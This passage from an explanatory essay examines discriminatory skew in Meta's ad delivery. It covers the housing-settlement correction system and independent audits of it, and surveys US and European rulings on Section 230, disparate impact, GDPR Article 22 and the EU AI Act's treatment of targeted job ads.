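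| Requirement | Target share of ads | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex variance within 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex variance within 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race variance within 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race variance within 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including slightly lower ones for ads with at least 300 impressions. Its narrowest margin was in early 2024, when 81.4% of those ads had a race variance within 10%, against a target of 80.1%.

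Meta proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse received totals for each ad, such as how many impressions went to each group, and used them to recalculate the variances. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but not that the totals were right.

Guidehouse had no records of individual users from the periods it reviewed, so it created a synthetic dataset to test Meta's method. The test led Meta to discover that its software had been drawing smaller samples of eligible people than it should have, which it fixed in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of its calculations because advertisers had also put them in a second category, such as employment. Meta still met the targets when Guidehouse included these ads.

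The Justice Department said Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes. But Guidehouse placed no test ads and got no information about what the correction cost advertisers, so it could confirm that Meta had met the agreed targets without learning whether more people were seeing housing ads.

### The same ads with and without the correction

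The Justice Department and Meta both presented the system as an important advance. The department predicted that it would substantially reduce variance and hoped that other companies would follow. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) cited Guidehouse's findings as confirmation that the company had met the agreed standards. By then Meta had voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads.

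Imana and colleagues carried out the first fully independent test. They ran each ad with and without the correction, which they switched on by labelling the ad as a housing ad, and compared the results. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers couldn't run those without the correction. They instead advertised a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and a financial service.

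Each audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers tested six ads on three audiences, once for race and once for sex, which made 36 pairs.

Race variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs used to test it. In 15 of those pairs, the corrected variance was below 5%. The effect on sex was harder to see because variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the correction. This suggests that some ads that count toward Meta's targets for sex would have been balanced anyway.

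The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is somewhat circular, since the corrected ads are bound to be close to their own average. But checking how many people on the researchers' lists had accounts that Meta could match gave almost the same figures, 43% Black and 45% male. The corrected ads also had similar audiences whether they were for golf or a hair product, which would be unlikely if the system had no effect.

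On average, the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people for the same budget, and each person cost 12.02% more to reach. An employer with a fixed budget would therefore have reached a more balanced but smaller audience.

The two versions of each ad ran on different lists of voters so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers might therefore have differed between them, although repeating each test on three audiences reduces this concern. The measured effect of the correction also includes the effect of anything else Meta does differently when an ad has a housing label.

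### A weaker correction for jobs and credit

The researchers then ran the hair product ad with an employment label and with a credit label, targeting three audiences. With a housing label, the audience it reached was 43% to 44% Black. With an employment or credit label, it was 55% to 60% Black, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. The variance stayed above the 10% the settlement treats as acceptable for housing.

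This is only one ad, and it wasn't for a job or a loan, but the pattern was the same on all three audiences. A plausible reason is that the settlement set targets only for housing, so Meta was free to apply a weaker correction elsewhere. The correction seems to have done little for job ads, which are the subject of most of the best-known evidence of skew.

### What the terms left open

Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads, partly because the settlement counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example. If a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half of the impressions. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, although the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. Measuring variance by the number of people reached would fix this.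 There is no evidence that Meta's system behaved this way, but Guidehouse's calculations wouldn't have revealed it.

Another gap is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally toward the targets. The race target allows 19% of ads to exceed a 10% variance, and those could be the largest ones. To see how much this might matter, the researchers took a sample of about 33,000 US political ads from 2024 and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the sample's 1.3 billion impressions.

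Housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones, and the researchers don't claim that Meta exempted its biggest customers. Guidehouse's results are slight evidence that it didn't. Between May and August 2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% threshold for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. An ad with a million impressions could still have missed the threshold, and Guidehouse could have checked for this by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed. Imana and colleagues recommend this comparison, as well as separate targets for large and small ads.

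The settlement also allows leveling down, which means making outcomes equal by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. Suppose an ad would have reached 600 men and 400 women, with one impression each. If the system cuts this to 390 men and 390 women, the variance falls from 10% to zero, but 10 fewer women see the ad.

Something like this happened in the tests. Without the correction, the hair product ad went disproportionately to Black users and to women. In four of its six pairs, the correction reduced the ad's reach in both groups, including the one that had been getting less. In a fifth pair, reach fell a good deal in one group without a corresponding gain in the other.

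The harm from leveling down depends on what the ad offers. If 600 men and 400 women see an ad for a single flat, and each is equally likely to get it, the chance that it goes to a woman is 40%. If 390 of each see it, the chance is 50%. Women as a group are better off even though fewer of them saw the ad, because somebody will get the flat either way. But if the ad is for a course with unlimited places, the people who no longer see it lose a chance without anyone else gaining one. A rule against reducing an ad's total impressions would prevent the worst cases, but it wouldn't settle who pays for the extra impressions.

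### Splitting the budget

To test whether the extra cost was avoidable, Imana and colleagues compared Meta's system with a much simpler method called budget splitting. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign corrected by Meta's system.

In the large majority of the 36 comparisons, budget splitting reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost per person. The researchers don't establish why it was cheaper. Perhaps each small campaign could be shown to the people in its own group who were cheapest to reach, whereas Meta's system had to keep correcting a campaign whose delivery was skewing toward one group.

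Equal budgets can buy unequal reach. If it costs 2 cents to reach a man and 2.5 cents to reach a woman, $10 for each sex reaches 500 men and 400 women. An advertiser running separate campaigns for men and women could move money between them until each reached the same number of people, and would at least see what it was paying for. Under Meta's system, advertisers don't learn how their bids changed or what the change cost them.

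Meta's targeting limits stop housing and job advertisers from aiming a campaign at one sex, so they can't split their budgets between men and women themselves. Lambrecht and Tucker ran into this obstacle when they tried to run separate ads for men and women. Meta could split the budgets for advertisers, and could also use the estimates of race it already makes. It would then be openly sorting people by sex and estimated race, which may be harder to defend in court than using a model that receives neither, even if the two methods have the same effect.

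Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in the state agency's real campaign on Google in early 2025. Google lets advertisers target users it has labelled male or female, but advertisers can't directly target the many users who have no label. Splitting the budget only between men and women would have left out all of these users. They may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so correcting one kind of exclusion would have caused another.

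Corpus and Koenecke therefore designed a split that still reached unlabelled users. It produced less skew than ignoring sex and cost less than targeting only users labelled as men or women. More detailed targeting raised costs in their case but lowered them in the tests on Meta. The results don't conflict, because the tests on Meta compared splitting with an expensive correction.

An advertiser that splits its own budget can also choose its own standard, such as the makeup of the local population, or correct for something other than sex and race. For example, Corpus and Koenecke mention a California food benefits campaign whose ads reached too few Spanish speakers, and Meta's system has no setting for language.

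Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. This would help when ads reach fewer women because the software predicts that women will ignore them, but not when the cause is other advertisers paying more to reach women.

### When the oversight ended

There seems to be no public account of whether Meta kept the system running after court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. In a paper published shortly before that date, Corpus and Koenecke describe the system as still in use. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company policies, shows that in August Meta still had a help page about rejected housing and job ads. But that page concerns the ad categories, which date from the 2019 settlement. Meta could keep those categories while weakening or switching off the correction.

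By then, the Justice Department had little reason to seek more oversight, because President Trump's order against disparate-impact liability (Federal Register, 2025) had made enforcement a low priority. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that the department also told its staff to use the disparate-impact standard more narrowly.

Meta may well have kept the system, since it had already paid to build it and could still face claims under the Fair Housing Act. The job and credit ads are the best evidence of how well the system would work without supervision, because Meta applied the correction to them voluntarily, with no agreed targets and no outside reviewer. In the one test available, those ads were skewed almost as much as ads without the correction.

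## Whether skewed delivery is the platform's own act

Meta settled the US housing case, so no court decided whether the skew was Meta's own doing. The question matters well beyond housing, because the law usually holds a company responsible for what it does and much less often for what it fails to prevent. For example, Meta may be discriminating if it steers a job ad away from women, but perhaps nobody is discriminating if women merely happen not to see it.

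### The case for calling it an act

A newspaper prints the same job ad in every copy. If most of its readers are men, mostly men will see the ad, but the newspaper hasn't picked them. Facebook decides separately for each person whether to show the ad. Meta chose what the software maximises and wrote the auction rules. Advertisers can't control which eligible people see their ads.

Meta can also foresee the skew. It may not know in advance who will see a particular ad for nursery nurses, but since 2019 auditors have repeatedly shown that such ads go mostly to women. And Meta could reduce the skew, as it did by race with its correction for US housing ads. That correction made people more expensive to reach, which is a reason to hesitate but doesn't make the skew unavoidable.

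Foresight alone would prove little, since a weather forecaster foresees storms without causing them. The argument depends on Meta having both foresight and control.

Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Many people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to throw him a rope, even if he drowns either way. A platform that doesn't show a woman a job ad can look like the bystander who doesn't throw the rope. It takes nothing from her, and she is no worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

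Automatic systems complicate this distinction. In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines people riding an automatically controlled train to save five lives. A man is trapped on the track ahead. The passengers could stop the train, but they let it run him over. Quinn counts this as doing harm, since the train kills the man and the passengers let it continue because they want it to keep moving. Meta's software also runs automatically, and Meta leaves it running because the company wants the clicks.

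The comparison is imperfect because the train takes a life the man already had, while the auction denies the woman a chance that nobody had promised her.

But people can fairly complain about how someone hands out a benefit even if they had no right to it. A man handing out job leaflets outside a station owes nobody a leaflet, but if he gives one to every man who passes and none to the women, the women can object. Discrimination law often works this way. Nobody has to open a café, but a café owner can't turn customers away because of their race. So for discrimination, whether the platform chose who got the ad, and by what rule, matters more than whether a missed ad is a harm or a missing benefit.

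The distinction is more useful for separating the causes of skew. When Meta's software predicts that women will ignore a job ad, Meta's own prediction keeps the ad from them. When shops outbid the employer for women's attention, Meta seems more to be allowing other people's choices to take effect. But Meta still designed the auction and decided that a shop's bid should count the same against a job ad as against another shop's ad, so it still bears some responsibility, though seemingly less than in the first case.

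### Visibility as a form of power

Scholars made related arguments about search engines before Facebook existed. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically favoured some websites, often popular or wealthy ones, and hid others. They doubted that a biased search engine would lose users to a better one, because people who don't know what a search engine has left out can't tell that they should switch.

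Bucher's *Want to Be on the Top?* (2012) examined Facebook's early feed ranking. The philosopher Michel Foucault had described a prison where inmates behave because a guard might be watching at any moment. Bucher found roughly the reverse on Facebook, where people adapt their behaviour because they might disappear from other people's feeds.

In *Do Not Recommend?* (2022), Gillespie argued that reducing the reach of posts a platform considers misleading or close to breaking the rules is a form of content moderation, just like removing them. Platforms tend to treat it as part of recommendation instead, and a post's author may never find out. A company that limits a post's reach on purpose is clearly acting, so the harder cases are those where the software does this without anyone having chosen that result.

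The philosopher Seth Lazar addresses those cases more directly in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2023). He argues that the companies that run these systems govern how people communicate and can't avoid shaping who gets attention. He concludes that they need to justify how they distribute it, and that claiming to be neutral isn't enough.

These works make a good case that platforms have power over what people see, but they don't establish that any particular skew is wrong or that a court should treat it as discrimination. A company can be answerable for a system in general without having wronged a particular woman who wasn't shown an ad.

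### Intention, demand and limited space

Intent matters a great deal when deciding whether to call someone a bigot, but rather less when deciding who should fix a system that keeps producing the same result. This weakens a platform's most natural defence, which is that nobody intended the skew. No engineer at Meta told the software to keep women away from jobs as mechanics, and blaming people for results they didn't want seems unfair. But a company that learns of a skew and changes nothing has decided to accept it, even if it still doesn't want it.

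The law doesn't always require intent either. Under Dutch law, for example, it doesn't matter whether discrimination is deliberate or accidental (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

The case of the Dutch dating app Breeze also bears on a second defence, that the software only reflects what users like and what advertisers pay for. Breeze has about 30,000 active users a month and shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day, favouring those most likely to lead to a match. Some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity. The company suspected that its software was showing dark-skinned people less often, and in 2023 it asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to correct this.

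The software worked from profile texts and users' past likes, and had no access to their photographs or ethnicity. The Institute accepted that users are legally free to prefer dates of a particular ethnicity. But it concluded that the app indirectly discriminated against dark-skinned users by showing them less often, because the service worked less well for them. Breeze therefore had to correct the effect, and the Institute did not regard the correction as favouring dark-skinned users.

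A ranking can also exaggerate the preferences it supposedly reflects. Suppose 100 people would be suitable dates for a user, and the app predicts a 10% chance of a match with each of the 80 light-skinned people and 9% with each of the 20 dark-skinned people. If the app showed people in proportion to those chances, about 18% of the profiles would belong to dark-skinned people, but if it showed only the five people with the highest chances, all five would be light-skinned.

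The Breeze decision has weaknesses as a precedent. The Institute relied on the company's own suspicions and didn't measure the skew. Breeze offered no justification, so the Institute never decided whether one could have succeeded. Breeze also wanted to be told it could make the change, so its interests differed from Meta's.

Advertisers' wishes don't fully explain skewed ads either. Brody, the former lawyer in the college ads case, describes a construction workers' union that bought Facebook ads showing women and didn't target either sex. The audience was still two-thirds male. On customers' preferences, he cites a 1941 US Supreme Court ruling that a railway could not use low demand among Black passengers for the same service as a reason to deny one of them equal treatment. He takes this to mean that a platform can't assume every member of a group wants what most of the group wants.

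That principle is hard to apply to all ads, because every prediction generalises from other people. Showing ads for nappies mainly to new parents also treats them as typical of their group, and few people object. The principle is much more persuasive for ads about jobs, housing and education, and for traits such as race and sex that discrimination law covers.

Platforms can also point out, correctly, that every ranking has to omit something, but this doesn't address a complaint about who misses out. A restaurant with ten tables must turn people away on a busy night, and it still can't choose whom to turn away by race. Even a fair system will produce some uneven audiences by chance, so a court that treats skew as an act must eventually decide how much is too much. The US housing settlement set thresholds of 5% and 10%, but most discrimination laws contain no such number.

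### What the D.C. court decided

In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., sued Meta, alleging that the company's software disproportionately shows ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. The complaint followed the 2024 audit of education ads by Imana and colleagues. According to Brody, the suit is the first to challenge discrimination by Meta in education advertising, and one of the few that concern ad delivery alone.

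On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*).

The case depends on who decides which people see an ad. As the order describes it, Meta and the advertiser choose the target audience together, but the complaint alleges that Meta "acts alone" in deciding which members of that audience receive the ad. An advertiser that targeted everyone therefore can't be the one steering the ad toward some users over others.

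The first claim relies on the District's Human Rights Act, which forbids businesses that serve the public from denying anyone the full and equal enjoyment of their services because of race. The Equal Rights Center argues that personalised ads are one of the services Meta provides. Meta itself promotes its ads to users as relevant and useful. The judge called the allegation an "archetypal" example of what the law prohibits.

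Meta argued that a different part of the Act applied, which bans ads indicating that a business will unlawfully refuse people. A landlord's notice saying "no Black tenants" would break that rule. The judge found that the rule didn't apply because nobody had accused Meta of announcing that its services were closed to Black users. If Meta had won this point, a company could have escaped the Act by excluding people silently, which is harder for those people to discover than a notice.

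The judge also found that the complaint adequately alleged disparate impact. A plaintiff has to identify a specific practice and connect it to the disparity. Here, the practice was Meta's use of its delivery software, and the disparity was that Black users were more likely to see certain ads. The judge's reasoning on this point concerns only disparate impact, and it doesn't address whether Meta might have a good business reason for the disparity. Brody, however, reads the order as accepting both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

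The second claim is that Meta misleads its users. Meta tells them that it shows them the ads most relevant and valuable to them. If it steers college ads partly by race, those statements could be misleading, and so could leaving out the role of race. Under the parts of the District's consumer protection law at issue, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that any consumer was misled.

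The consumer protection law also helps when people don't know which ads they have missed. It lets a public interest organisation sue on behalf of a group of consumers, in this case Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District. Meta objected that the complaint didn't say how many of these users, if any, had received the for-profit ads. The judge replied that this concerned whether the organisation would win, not whether it could sue.

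### Whether federal immunity covers steering

Meta's broadest defence was Section 230, a federal law from 1996 that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, for example, the person accused can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Meta argued that the colleges had written the ads and that the lawsuit was an attempt to hold Meta liable for publishing them.

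The D.C. Superior Court disagreed. Judge Williams followed a 2024 ruling by another judge of the same court, which held that Section 230 covers only harms that originate in particular third-party content. She found that the harms alleged here came from steering the ads by race, which she called "this act". She did not think the colleges' content became the source of the harm just because there would be nothing to steer without their ads.

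Her distinction is clearest when the ad itself is harmless. A job ad for mechanics harms nobody, so a complaint that only men saw it must be about delivery. College ads are a harder case. Part of the complaint is that for-profit colleges often leave students with debts and low earnings, so some of the harm depends on what the ads were selling. Meta could return to this argument later.

Refusing to dismiss a case lets it proceed without deciding whether the defendant is liable. At this stage, a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they would amount to a legal claim. According to the order, a case can go ahead even if success looks "very remote and unlikely." The Equal Rights Center (2025) called the order a "key ruling", which is fair given its legal importance, but the group still has to prove that the steering happened. The published audit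 used North Carolina voters, so the group may need other evidence about users in Washington.

The judge gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint. Brody described the case as pending that November, and no trial, settlement or ruling on whether Meta discriminated seems to have been publicly reported since.

### The Dutch and French rulings

European equality bodies have gone further than the D.C. court by concluding that Meta discriminated. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job ads to Dutch users. The complaint followed Global Witness's tests.

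The result depended on who had to prove what. The complainants only had to present facts that suggested discrimination, not explain how the software worked, and the lopsided audiences in Global Witness's tests were enough. Meta then had to show that it had not discriminated, and it "was unable to rebut the presumption", in the words of MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

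Meta did not refute that using data on people's sex could promote stereotyping. The Institute was concerned that software that learns from people's clicks can form a stereotyped picture of them if nobody monitors it. According to Dotto, the Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the software.

Global Witness's tests did not separate discrimination from differences in qualifications or interest. The Dutch ruling shows that Meta, which had the data, didn't persuade the Institute that those differences explained the results, but it doesn't show that they were unimportant. It seems sensible to expect the company to explain the results when outsiders can see only the audience and the company can inspect everything else. But the same evidence might fail in a court that expects the complainant to prove the cause.

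The Institute did not accept every complaint. According to the complainants' lawyer, Berty Bannor, the tests had also found that some ads went more to certain age groups, but the Institute made no finding of age discrimination (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, "Discrimination in Meta's job ad algorithm confirmed in the Netherlands", October 2026). Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

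HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reported that the Institute had "ordered" Meta to change the software. That word is too strong, because the Institute's decisions look like court judgments but are advisory, and Meta could ignore this one without breaking an order. But if the complainants went to court, the judge would have to consider the Institute's findings. A Dutch lawyer told Dotto that the ruling could also lead to fines or instructions from the data protection regulator.

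France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It classed this as indirect discrimination, as the Dutch body had, although "because of their gender" sounds more like direct discrimination, which is generally harder to justify in European law.

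This decision is also a recommendation. In it, the French rights watchdog asked Meta Ireland and Facebook France to make sure that job ads do not discriminate, as NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reported. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Meta had three months to fix the problem, a period that would have ended in January 2026. Anadolu's report came nine months after that and didn't mention any change by Meta.

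### Insurance ads and job applications

Before the D.C. case, a California appeals court considered who is responsible when people don't see an ad. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. California's civil rights law generally requires intentional discrimination. The court found that she had alleged it, because Facebook's tools openly sorted people by age and sex. She didn't need to show that anybody at Facebook disliked women or older people.

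The court also refused to apply Section 230. It held that, on the facts alleged, Facebook had helped to develop the unlawful content by designing tools that used age and sex to decide who received an ad. The D.C. judge refused to apply it for a different reason. In her view, Meta's steering was separate from the ads, so it didn't matter whether Meta had helped to create them.

*Liapes* was partly about targeting, because advertisers had used Facebook's tools to choose which ages and sexes to target, so it is a weaker precedent for a case where the advertiser targets everyone and only delivery is skewed. The court was also ruling on whether the complaint could proceed, and nobody had yet proved the allegations.

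*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that the employers made the decisions and it only supplied the software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, since the employers had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday said in that dispute that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its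 software during the relevant period.

The case matters for rankings because the claim covers software that scores and sorts applicants, as well as software that rejects them outright. If a company ranks a person 400th of 500 applicants and the employer reads only the first 50 applications, the employer will never see that person's application, even though the company has not formally rejected it.

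Like the others, *Mobley* has so far established that a claim can proceed, not that the software discriminated.

### If a ranking is speech

Companies also argue that ranking is a form of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference. A newspaper editor expresses a view about what matters by putting one story on the front page and leaving another out, and the companies say they do much the same when they rank items in a feed.

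The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the laws' full scope. But the majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards.

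The majority left open how to treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own. Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that software which simply gives people whatever they seem to like might not express anything. An ad auction looks closer to such software than to a newspaper's front page, because it ranks ads by bids and predicted clicks. Meta's quality score may reflect some judgement about ads, but nobody at Meta intends to express the view that men should be mechanics.

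Section 230 protects platforms from liability for information that somebody else provided. If a platform defends a ranking as its own speech, a court may decide that Section 230 doesn't cover the ranking.

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. Section 230 therefore did not protect TikTok from Nylah's mother's claims about those recommendations.

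*Moody* and *Anderson* need not conflict. When an editor compiles a book of other people's poems, the selection and arrangement can be the editor's speech while the poems remain information from others. On this view, a platform could have both First Amendment and Section 230 protection, because Congress meant Section 230 to cover publishers' ordinary choices. *Anderson* treats the choice as separate from the video, so a claim about the choice falls outside Section 230.

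Other courts have not followed *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. A New York appeals court reached a similar result that year in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Buffalo. It added that even if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them.

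The D.C. ruling offers a way to avoid this problem by treating the steering as conduct. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took a comparable approach on 10 April 2026, in a case where the state accuses Meta of designing Instagram to be addictive to young people. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the court held that Section 230 did not bar the claims because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from the content. The table shows that a ruling can depend heavily on how the court describes the same ranking.

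| The court sees the ranking as | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing other people's content | Usually protects the platform | May protect it |
| The platform's own speech | Doesn't protect it, under *Anderson* | Likely protects it if the ranking reflects the platform's own standards |
| Conduct or product design | Doesn't protect it, under the D.C. and Massachusetts rulings | Usually gives less protection |

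The legal group WLF rejects the third description. It told the court that the state was really complaining about Meta's publication of other people's speech, so both Section 230 and the First Amendment required dismissal (WLF, *Massachusetts v. Meta*, 2026). The objection is serious because almost any editorial choice can be redescribed as "design", and a state that disliked a platform's politics could use that label to attack its feed.

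But the First Amendment defence looks weak for job and housing ads. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city forbid a newspaper from sorting its job ads into columns for men and women. The newspaper argued that the layout was an editorial judgement, but the Court answered that the ads were commercial and that the sex discrimination they aided was illegal. The newspaper had sorted the ads as employers wished, whereas an employer on Facebook may not have asked for its ads to be skewed by sex. However, a woman in Pittsburgh could still read the men's column, while a woman on Facebook can't read an ad she is never shown.

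### Trials and later rulings

Recent US cases about addictive design affect how far a discrimination case against a platform can get, though they don't decide whether the platform discriminates. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for features that had led to a child's mental distress, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. Verdicts like this require evidence about how a system works, which companies rarely have to produce if they can end a case early.

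On 10 August 2026, a federal appeals court in California made it somewhat less likely that Section 230 cases will end early. *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), by EPIC, a digital rights group that had supported the plaintiffs, explains that a company that loses a Section 230 argument must now wait for the trial court to finish before appealing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026) reports that the court also refused to postpone a trial due to start that week. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers a platform's design, so the disagreement over *Anderson* remains.

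### Who can still sue in the United States

Since President Trump's order of April 2025, the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact claims, the kind that best fits skewed delivery. Some agencies have removed the doctrine from their rules, and the federal employment regulator told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, complaints based only on disparate impact.

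But a president can't repeal a statute, so the effects vary by law. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing in 2015. People can still bring those claims themselves, and *Mobley* has continued without the government's help. Age claims are less secure, because some federal appeals courts have held that the relevant part of the age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants.

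The retreat does the most damage where only the government can act. Title VI covers most colleges because they take federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under it for disparate impact, which leaves enforcement of that part of the law to the agencies.

Private lawsuits also need a plaintiff, but a government department can investigate a platform without waiting for a victim to come forward, as the housing department did with Facebook. Civil rights groups can run audits, but they can't demand a company's internal records until a court lets their case proceed.

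Brody wants state attorneys general to take over some of this work by using consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, took a similar approach in 1968, when it found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising flats without disclosing that they wouldn't rent to Black tenants. The legal test for an unfair or deceptive practice also differs from the test for disparate impact, so this route could remain available even if courts narrowed disparate impact doctrine.

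A deception claim is limited because a company could answer it with disclosure. A landlord who openly refused Black tenants would not be deceiving anyone. Similarly, Meta could tell users that race or sex may affect which ads they see, and go on delivering the ads as before. A claim that the steering itself is unfair would be harder to avoid, but the plaintiff would then have to persuade a court that the skew was Meta's doing.

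## Rules written for ranking and automated decisions

A woman who never sees an ad for a mechanic's job is unlikely to sue, because she doesn't know what she missed. Rules that apply in advance don't depend on her suing. Some of these rules cover automated decisions about people, so they protect her only if not showing her the ad counts as a decision. Others regulate ranking directly, whether or not it counts as a decision.

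### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have "legal effects" on someone or "similarly significantly" affect them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The company must also give meaningful information about the logic involved.

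In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score was a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

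Like the credit score in SCHUFA, Meta's estimated action rate is a probability that largely determines what happens next. Meta also runs the auction that uses the estimate, so no person intervenes between the prediction and the result. After SCHUFA, it is fairly easy to argue that producing this estimate is an automated decision.

It is harder to argue that the effect on the woman is significant. Under guidelines that EU privacy regulators endorsed in 2018, targeted advertising usually isn't significant enough, with exceptions such as repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to people in financial trouble. But under the same guidelines, denying someone an employment opportunity is significant. She loses only a small chance of a job when she misses one ad, so a court might well decide that Article 22 doesn't apply. Missing ads for skilled trades for years could do her a great deal of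 harm, but Article 22 is written for single decisions.

The remedies are also poorly suited to ad auctions. She could ask for a review only if she knew about the ad, and nobody can review each auction when software runs it in a fraction of a second. A regulator could still act without her, because the Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

### Job ads on the EU's high-risk list

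The EU's AI Act lists particular uses of AI as high-risk, which mostly avoids the argument about decisions. One entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements" and "to analyse and filter job applications".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example very close to the woman's case. An advertiser on social media supplies criteria such as age or profession, and the system "identifies and prioritises potential audiences". The Commission classifies this system as high-risk because it affects who can learn about a vacancy. The example covers delivery as well as targeting. A system that profiles people to place job ads is always high-risk, even if a human reviewer is added.

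The draft excludes ads targeted only by where they appear. An employer could advertise for mechanics on a car repair website and reach almost only men, but a woman who visited the site would see the ad too. The draft may also exclude ads personalised only by real job requirements, such as a licence.

The draft also excludes from this entry an app that a job seeker uses to rank vacancies, because she controls the app and the employer doesn't. This exclusion is harder to defend, because she doesn't control the ranking, and the app could put mechanics' jobs at the bottom of her list just as Facebook could keep the ad from her. The draft does cover an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to job seekers, and a website that ranks self-employed people, such as plumbers, for customers.

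For existing employees, the draft defines a decision as any "act or omission" by the employer with material effects, and gives failure to promote someone as an example. The Commission evidently accepts that leaving someone out can be a decision, but this definition doesn't cover people the employer has never met.

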